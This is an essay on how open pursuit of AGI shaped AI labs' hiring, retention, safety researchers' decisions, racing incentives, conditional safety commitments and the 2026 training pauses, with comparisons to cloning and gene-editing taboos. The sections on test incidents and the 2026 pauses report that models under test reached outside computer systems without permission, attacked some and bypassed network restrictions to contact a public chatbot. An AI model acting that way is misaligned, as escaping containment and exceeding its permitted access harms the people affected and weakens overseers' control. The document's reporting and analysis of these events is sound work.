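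In July 2025, Wired reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". OpenAI was also reviewing pay across its research organization at the time, which suggests that he didn't expect the mission alone to keep people there. Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He said that employees were staying anyway, but those who turned Meta down also held a stake that was rising fast. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September.

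Reports that Meta failed to keep its AI staff also call for some caution. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* relied on a June 2025 social media post by the investor Deedy Das, who had heard of about three cases in a week. Das worked for Menlo Ventures, which had invested in Anthropic. The evidence is better that some of Meta's prized recruits soon left, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also reports.

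By 2025, naming AGI as a goal had become a weak signal of commitment. A founder who talked about it in 2010 risked ridicule, so researchers could infer that he meant it. Now that a chief executive could say the same thing with almost no risk, researchers had reason to look for evidence that was more expensive to produce, such as computing power. Zuckerberg told The Information that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most processors.

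Even a company named after its goal could lose its leader. Sutskever's laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

### Retention by company

Two analyses compare how well the main companies keep their people, but they measure different things.

| Company | Share of hires still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
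| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated the retention rates from public LinkedIn profiles, which can be wrong or out of date. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the hiring dates for Anthropic's figure as 2021 to early 2023. Anthropic was then very small, so its two-point lead over DeepMind could represent a handful of people. Meta's figure covers all employees, and the period includes its mass layoffs of 2022 and 2023, so it is almost useless as a measure of how AI researchers felt about working there.

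SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. It acknowledged that some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable startup and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff to recruit from. SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention figures for individual laboratories.

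The arrival figures are newer and come from Zeki Data, a British firm whose analysis Nolan reports. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and non-technical staff. But a company can raise its ratio of arrivals to departures just by hiring more. If two laboratories with 1,000 people each both lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20, even though they kept their staff equally well.

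Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by an average of about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. If those rates held in 2025, departures equalled roughly 21 percent of OpenAI's research staff at the start of the year and 7 percent of Anthropic's. Anthropic's faster growth therefore explains only part of its lead in retention.

The figures for Meta also depend on which employees are counted. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left, the best ratio among large technology companies. Meta could have that ratio and still be losing some of its highest-paid AI researchers.

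DeepMind's decline while it was still pursuing AGI is the most informative result. Its ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, and its share of research and engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Current and former employees blamed low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Many researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving Google's products. In 2025 DeepMind made it harder to publish by introducing tougher reviews and a six-month delay for some papers, restrictions that Stern's biologists would have wanted more money to accept.

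### How much the goal explains

The stated goal probably mattered most to hiring before about 2017, when few employers shared it and a small laboratory needed only a few dozen people. It can't explain much of the movement between laboratories since then, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have nearly the same official aim. Anthropic, which seldom uses the term "AGI", has kept its researchers at least as well as companies that use it constantly. Anthropic may still benefit from its reputation for pursuing a different goal, caution, but the cautious researchers who joined it also received very valuable shares.

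Money and computing power explain the timing and size of the job moves in 2025 better than an ambitious goal does. New laboratories can offer such a goal as easily as old ones, but Fortune (2026) reported that they struggled to match the cash that established companies paid. Axios reports that researchers also care about influencing what gets built and being free to follow their preferred technical approach, and that Amodei has worried privately about people joining Anthropic for the money.

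Belief in AGI also raised pay, although the theory of compensation predicts that a valued mission lowers it. A company that expects the first AGI to be worth trillions of dollars can justify an enormous offer to someone who might help build it sooner. According to Axios, some researchers think AI will eventually automate much of their work, so they want to earn as much as possible while their skills are scarce.

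No one has measured how many people the open pursuit of AGI drew into the field from universities or other industries, or how many it kept away. Its effect on who entered the field could be larger than the movement between companies. The laboratories now hire far beyond the original believers in AGI. SignalFire found in 2026 that their mix of staff was becoming more like that of large technology companies, and that recruiting and human resources alone made up 9.2 percent of staff.

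### Safety researchers inside the companies

Open pursuit of artificial general intelligence made the leading laboratories more alarming to people worried about AI, but also more attractive to them as employers. The laboratories had publicly agreed that the danger was real, and someone who joined could study the most advanced models and argue with the people who controlled them.

Some evidence suggests that employees change company policy. Researchers and other staff told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. An OpenAI investor said chief executives had to prioritize safety and accept regulation if they wanted to keep their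 best people.

These employees had a motive to claim influence, and OpenAI said it took its positions because its technology was advancing so quickly. Executives were also responding to a public backlash. Even if the employees are right, their account is more about which legislation OpenAI supported than how fast it trained models. Their influence also had limits. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi interpreted the firings as a warning against dissent.

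The case against joining is that safety researchers make the companies look more responsible and can make their products better. In 2017 researchers on the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and it did much to make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Paul Christiano, who led the original work, has argued that it sped up AI only slightly, since others would soon have found the method anyway, and that later safety research needed it. The same work can both speed up AI and help safety research, and a researcher can't easily do one without the other.

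Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers think less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first belief is the "better us than them" argument applied to a single job, and it has the same weakness, because every employee can use it at once.

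### Why some of them left

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic, a competitor, so the field's total effort on safety did not necessarily fall.

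In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI and asking for protection for employees who speak out (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Pay was one obstacle to speaking out, because OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. After this became public, the company said it would not enforce those terms. High pay in shares can keep people quiet even without such an agreement, since harming the company's reputation can reduce the value of their own savings.

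Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was unusual partly because he worked on making models more capable, not on safety. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

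*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that, unlike with earlier critics, important staff still at the company publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed, and Coxon told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that many who stayed were resigned to the race and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

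By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose reasons for leaving ranged from loss of control to military contracts. According to a summary by the Chinese site Huxiu, they had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they left after losing trust in the people in charge. Legg's kind of screening could not have prevented this, because it tested whether applicants could accept the goal, and those who left objected to how the companies pursued it.

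In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, asked all employees who prioritize safety to quit. He admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also said he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved.

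Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, less than Meta was reportedly willing to spend on a few researchers.

His advice is strongest for people who are hard to replace and have little say over what their employer does. It is weaker for people who can block a dangerous release or see evidence that outsiders can't get. Much of the remaining employees' influence also comes from the threat that they will leave, which works only if executives believe that some of them will. If every worried researcher left at once, the companies would lose valuable skills for a time, but nobody would remain inside to make the threat again.

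## What open pursuit did to risk-taking

Yoshua Bengio urged safety researchers to leave the leading AI companies partly because he thought they were not slowing a dangerous race enough. Open pursuit of AGI may have helped start that race. Once the aim was respectable, more people could found companies to pursue it, and more investors could fund them. A company with more rivals close behind loses more by waiting, so it has a stronger reason to test less, release sooner and accept weaker safeguards.

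Each step in this argument may not hold. Investors may put money into AI simply because existing products sell. A new company that is years behind the leaders puts little pressure on them. And a company that expects a careless release to drive away customers may become more careful when those customers have alternatives.

### Two models of risk with many developers

More developers can raise the risk even if none of them hurries. Suppose that releasing a system would be a disaster, and that each company able to release it independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. The chance that at least one of N companies releases it is then 1 − 0.95^N, which is 9.75 percent for two companies and about 40 percent for ten. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company decides for everyone.

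The formula assumes that companies make errors independently, but AI companies hire from one another, run similar tests and read the same research. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 5 percent however many companies there were. If decisions are public, a company that sees nine others hold back also has a reason to recheck its own conclusion.

That calculation leaves out competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, called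 enmity, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally safe rival win, where e is the teams' enmity, so it gains about εse/µ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the figure is above 1. When it is below 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams and their enmity.

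The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions makes up the whole gap in skill between the weakest possible team and the strongest. When µ is 5, it makes up only a fifth of that gap, so skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
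|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Information also raises the risk, which is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to complete safety, so it takes few precautions if the runner-up is close. Companies that openly pursue artificial general intelligence tend to publicize their capabilities in this way, because they advertise their progress as well as their goal. Secrecy is not clearly safer, since a secretive company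 still knows its own capability, and in the table this private knowledge carries less risk than full publicity only when µ is 5.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first AI matters and that precautions always slow a team down. They also give every team the same payoff after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a risk that falls only on the developer that ignores safety, which gives that developer a selfish reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the shared disaster and reaches a bleaker result, in which competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, because a company that holds back while a rival proceeds suffers the same disaster and also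 loses the prize.

Two of these assumptions failed in the chatbot market. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, but Google and Anthropic later sold models that competed with OpenAI's best, so a company could enter late and survive. Training on people's judgements, a precaution that came from safety researchers, also made ChatGPT more useful. AGI could still be different if the first such system could rapidly improve itself. Executives who expect this will act as though the model's assumptions hold, whether or not they do.

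### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT in 2022 but had let the public try it only in limited ways. That December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because errors could damage its reputation more. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and speed up its reviews.

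Just after Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that Google's head of AI governance had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready, and that one employee had called it "a pathological liar". Google labelled Bard an experiment and said that responsible AI remained a priority.

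This is good evidence that a rival's release can lower a company's precautions, but weaker evidence that openly pursuing AGI does. Google accepted more risk a month before Sundar Pichai publicly adopted general AI as a goal, and it feared losing its search business.

The norm that broke down that winter was mainly against releasing unreliable products. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrawn the public demo after three days because critics showed that it invented facts. ChatGPT invented facts too, but so many people used it that caution began to look like a commercial disadvantage.

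### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given employees and outside testers only days to examine some new models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The Decoder noted that shortly after these reports, OpenAI updated its safety framework to rely on automated tests, with in-depth reviews as a supplement.

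Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, since a computer can run in an hour what once took a team a week, but automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has already thought to look for. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Competition probably contributed to the shorter schedule, although a company that releases models more often would have less time to test each one even without rivals.

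### Promises that depend on rivals

Two companies have stated in writing that their precautions may depend on what competitors do. One is OpenAI, which in April 2025 added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that says which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

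The conditions are sensible for one company, but they would offer little protection if every company adopted them. Every company's safeguards could then settle just above those of the least careful developer, and each company could truthfully report that it had added little to a risk somebody else had created. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework showing how it would meet new laws in California and the European Union, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

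Anthropic made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It dropped that commitment in a new version released on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic argued, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

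City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer have to pause if it believed it did not lead its competitors. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly when capabilities are public, taking fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic could continue in a tight race, when pausing would be hardest and perhaps most valuable.

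Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its promise if other developers did not make similar ones, so the change was less abrupt than some headlines suggested. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and outside reviews, including METR's critical review of October 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

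The clauses that let the two companies relax their safeguards are the best evidence that competition weakens precautions, because both companies had reason to make their commitments sound as unconditional as possible. But the clauses only permit a company to relax its safeguards, and it may never do so.

### Capital and the cost of waiting

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026 they planned to spend as much as $740 billion, the sum of the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers of existing products, and the companies would have built many of them without any talk of AGI. The goal of AGI matters more to investors in a company like OpenAI, which was losing money and could offer them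 mostly a share in what it might one day build.

Whatever the reason for the spending, it makes waiting expensive. If a company buys $50 billion of AI chips that stay useful for five years, the chips lose about $27 million of their value every day. Two idle weeks would cost almost $400 million, not counting lost sales.

Debt adds to the pressure. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was increasing risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was worried about financial stability, but companies also have to repay their lenders even if a model hasn't passed its safety tests.

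In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also stated that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Dario Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pressure therefore depends more on how many companies are close to the front than on how many have declared AGI as a goal, and SoftBank's declaration did not make any company's next model more urgent.

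### Incidents during tests

In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were testing reached external computer systems without permission, and in some cases attacked them. Haste could explain this, but so could honest mistakes about what the models could do.

OpenAI's later changes suggest that the computing power needed for monitoring played some part. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models could use software tools, and had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. It estimated that the broader monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. A company with no close rival could have devoted that computing power to monitoring sooner, although it might also have seen no need to.

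### What openness made possible

Companies that say they are building AGI get asked how they will do it safely. They publish safety frameworks partly in response, and at least one framework has led a company to slow development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its tests and slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. It released the model on 3 September, so the delay was short, but the published rule gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

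Openness can also make caution a competitive advantage, because recruits can choose a company for its responsible practices only if it makes them public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. In the race model, precautions would then increase a team's capability. Amodei has an obvious interest in the story, and he admits that the method works best for a leading company, whose progress also speeds up the whole field.

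Secret pursuit could have been worse. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. A secret AGI project could similarly hide an accident from the people best able to prevent the next one. Silence also does not reliably prevent a race. DeepMind often said little about AGI in its early years, but Musk was still frightened of it.

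### The pauses of 2026

In a simple race model, no company slows down alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic each did so in 2026. In the summer, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 25 September, it said it was again pausing training of its most advanced models, because a model under test had bypassed its network restrictions five days earlier and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, observed that the improvements OpenAI made after the summer's incidents had evidently not been enough.

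OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It disclosed this only on 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Altman and Brockman later wrote, without giving a figure, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The company also had selfish reasons to stop, since further intrusions could have led to lawsuits and stricter laws. This fits the model in which careless developers bear the risk themselves.

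Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model without waiting for an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

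The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continued. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic kept this up as progress accelerated, Lifland expects the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

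Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead while giving everyone else hardly any more time to prepare. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Each company had decided for itself when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again.

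Delay is also useful only if somebody uses the time. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for security and regulation, since companies could have isolated their test systems better, and governments could have written laws, without a more capable model to study.

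### How much to blame on the change in norms

Competition can lead companies to take fewer precautions even when their work breaks no taboo. Building airliners had been respectable for a century when, in 2011, Boeing hurried to offer the 737 MAX because Airbus was winning orders for a more efficient rival. Two of the new aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later found that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's mistakes.

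The loss of AGI's stigma probably contributed most to risk-taking before 2019, when it helped OpenAI find researchers and money. OpenAI's ChatGPT later made Google hurry, and from then on ordinary competition explains more of the risk-taking. Google relaxed its caution to protect its search business, and pressure from rivals led Anthropic, which seldom uses the term "AGI", to withdraw its promise to pause.

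Belief in AGI probably still makes the race more intense, because an executive who expects the first AGI to be worth trillions of dollars will dread coming second (a higher level of enmity, in the race model). But an executive could hold this belief privately. Stating it publicly adds to the risk only if it attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, or if rivals hear it and speed up, as OpenAI's founders did.

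Google might have stayed well ahead and cautious for longer if AGI had remained disreputable, though it was already losing people because of its caution. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google that the company would not release, and they left in 2021 to found Character.AI. Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release.

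## Whether the taboo can be restored

Campaigners who want companies to stop pursuing superintelligence are trying to restore a stigma that the goal has lost. Reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing have both stayed unacceptable for decades. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with almost the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Neither has ever had a large industry behind it, so they are better evidence of how to preserve a stigma than of how to restore one.

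### Human cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Its scientists removed the genetic material from a sheep's egg, fused the egg with an udder cell from another sheep, and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb born from the 277 eggs they fused this way.

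The Roslin team did not want to clone people, but governments reacted as if somebody soon would. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. Nineteen European countries signed a protocol against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001.

A worldwide agreement was much harder to reach. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain allowed. The negotiators gave up on a treaty, and in March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United States has never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning, although some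 states have banned it.

The stigma against human cloning survived these gaps in the law. In December 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious sect, claimed that a cloned girl had been born, but it offered no evidence and few scientists believed it. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported that they had cloned two monkeys, which removed some technical doubts, yet no reputable laboratory is known to have tried the method on people. One reason is that few people want human cloning. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and in a May 2001 Gallup poll, 88 percent of Americans said that cloning humans was morally wrong.

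### Edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene to protect them from HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to stop the father from passing on his infection. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned the work, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

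In a 2020 worldwide policy review, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies, of which 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, Congress has forbidden the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of the procedure.

Some companies nevertheless began to pursue heritable gene editing openly in 2025. Manhattan Genomics said it wanted to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Preventive, founded by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million to research whether heritable editing can be done safely, and promised not to proceed unless it can. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was among Preventive's investors.

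He Jiankui had worked largely in secret, whereas these companies argued publicly that careful people should reconsider the rule, much as OpenAI's founders had defended AGI. The taboo on stating the aim has therefore weakened more than the prohibition on carrying it out. In May 2025 three international organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, and neither company has announced a pregnancy.

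### What kept the two stigmas in place

Law helped preserve both stigmas, even though it was incomplete. A Chinese court punished He Jiankui under general rules on medical practice, before China had a law written for his case. But no country is known to prohibit developing superintelligence. California and European Union laws on advanced AI require companies to manage and report risks, which implies that the work itself is legitimate.

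The medical profession could also punish people without waiting for a court. Anyone who wants to create a cloned or edited baby needs doctors, a clinic and usually a licence, and university scientists can lose their jobs or the chance to publish. AI researchers need no licence. The companies that could dismiss them for building superintelligence hired them to build it, and can publish the results on their own websites.

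Weak demand made both prohibitions easy to keep. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose one without it, so they lose little by giving up editing. Companies and investors would lose a great deal by giving up superintelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If investors will pay that much after reading such a warning, they attach no stigma to the goal.

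Violations also have to be visible before anyone can punish them. A genetic test can confirm that a baby was cloned or edited, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a company could use a very capable model internally for months before outsiders knew. Training the largest models is easier to detect because it takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. A government could therefore limit computing power, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a company could reach the same ability after five years with about 3 percent of the original amount.

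Superintelligence thus lacks most of what protected the other two stigmas. Civil nuclear power is a closer comparison, because it was a respectable industry that lost its standing. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power and Italy closed its reactors. Germany shut its last ones in 2023. A visible disaster can evidently create a stigma strong enough to end a valuable industry. But China kept building reactors, and a similar outcome for AI would move the danger to another country instead of removing it.

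### Proposals to make the goal unacceptable

In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted a moral backlash that could delay AGI more than formal regulation would. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to turn vague fears into moral disgust. Researchers would then leave the field because friends, partners and relatives despised their work, and investors would treat AI as they treat tobacco or weapons. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they were used to high status and had never had to learn to cope with hostility.

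Miller's own examples suggest that stigma can damage a field without ending it. He says it has damaged behaviour genetics and intelligence research, yet people still work in both, and he describes them as unusually disagreeable and self-sufficient. A stigma on AI might similarly drive out the researchers who care most about moral criticism and leave the work to those who care least. That would be worthwhile only if enough of them left to slow progress substantially.

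Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues more from strategy than from disgust. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he lists four ways a race to AGI could end. The racers could stop by agreement or under outside pressure. One could win and stop the others. They could destroy one another's ability to race. Or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time.

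Aguirre thinks the second outcome is much less attractive than it sounds, because the winner would need the power to disable every rival, including states with nuclear weapons. Those states would have reason to attack first. In the fourth outcome, he expects people either to lose control of their systems or to go to war with them. He concludes that no human group can win, so the first outcome is the only good one. He proposes legal caps on computing power and strict liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Companies would remain free to build powerful AI tools that lack this combination.

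If leaders accepted Aguirre's argument, international rivalry would become easier to manage. A country that expects to benefit from winning should race whatever its rival does, but one that expects even the winner to lose control of the system should prefer to hold back, provided it can check that its rival is doing the same. The argument assumes that nobody will learn to control such systems in time, so anyone who thinks their own side might learn has less reason to stop.

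The Future of Life Institute tried to turn this position into a public norm with its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people signed later.

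The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, and 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. This suggests that many people would welcome a prohibition, although respondents committed to nothing by answering, and the 64 percent combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were not among the first signatories. All three had signed the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a priority, but they were unwilling to give up the goal of building it.

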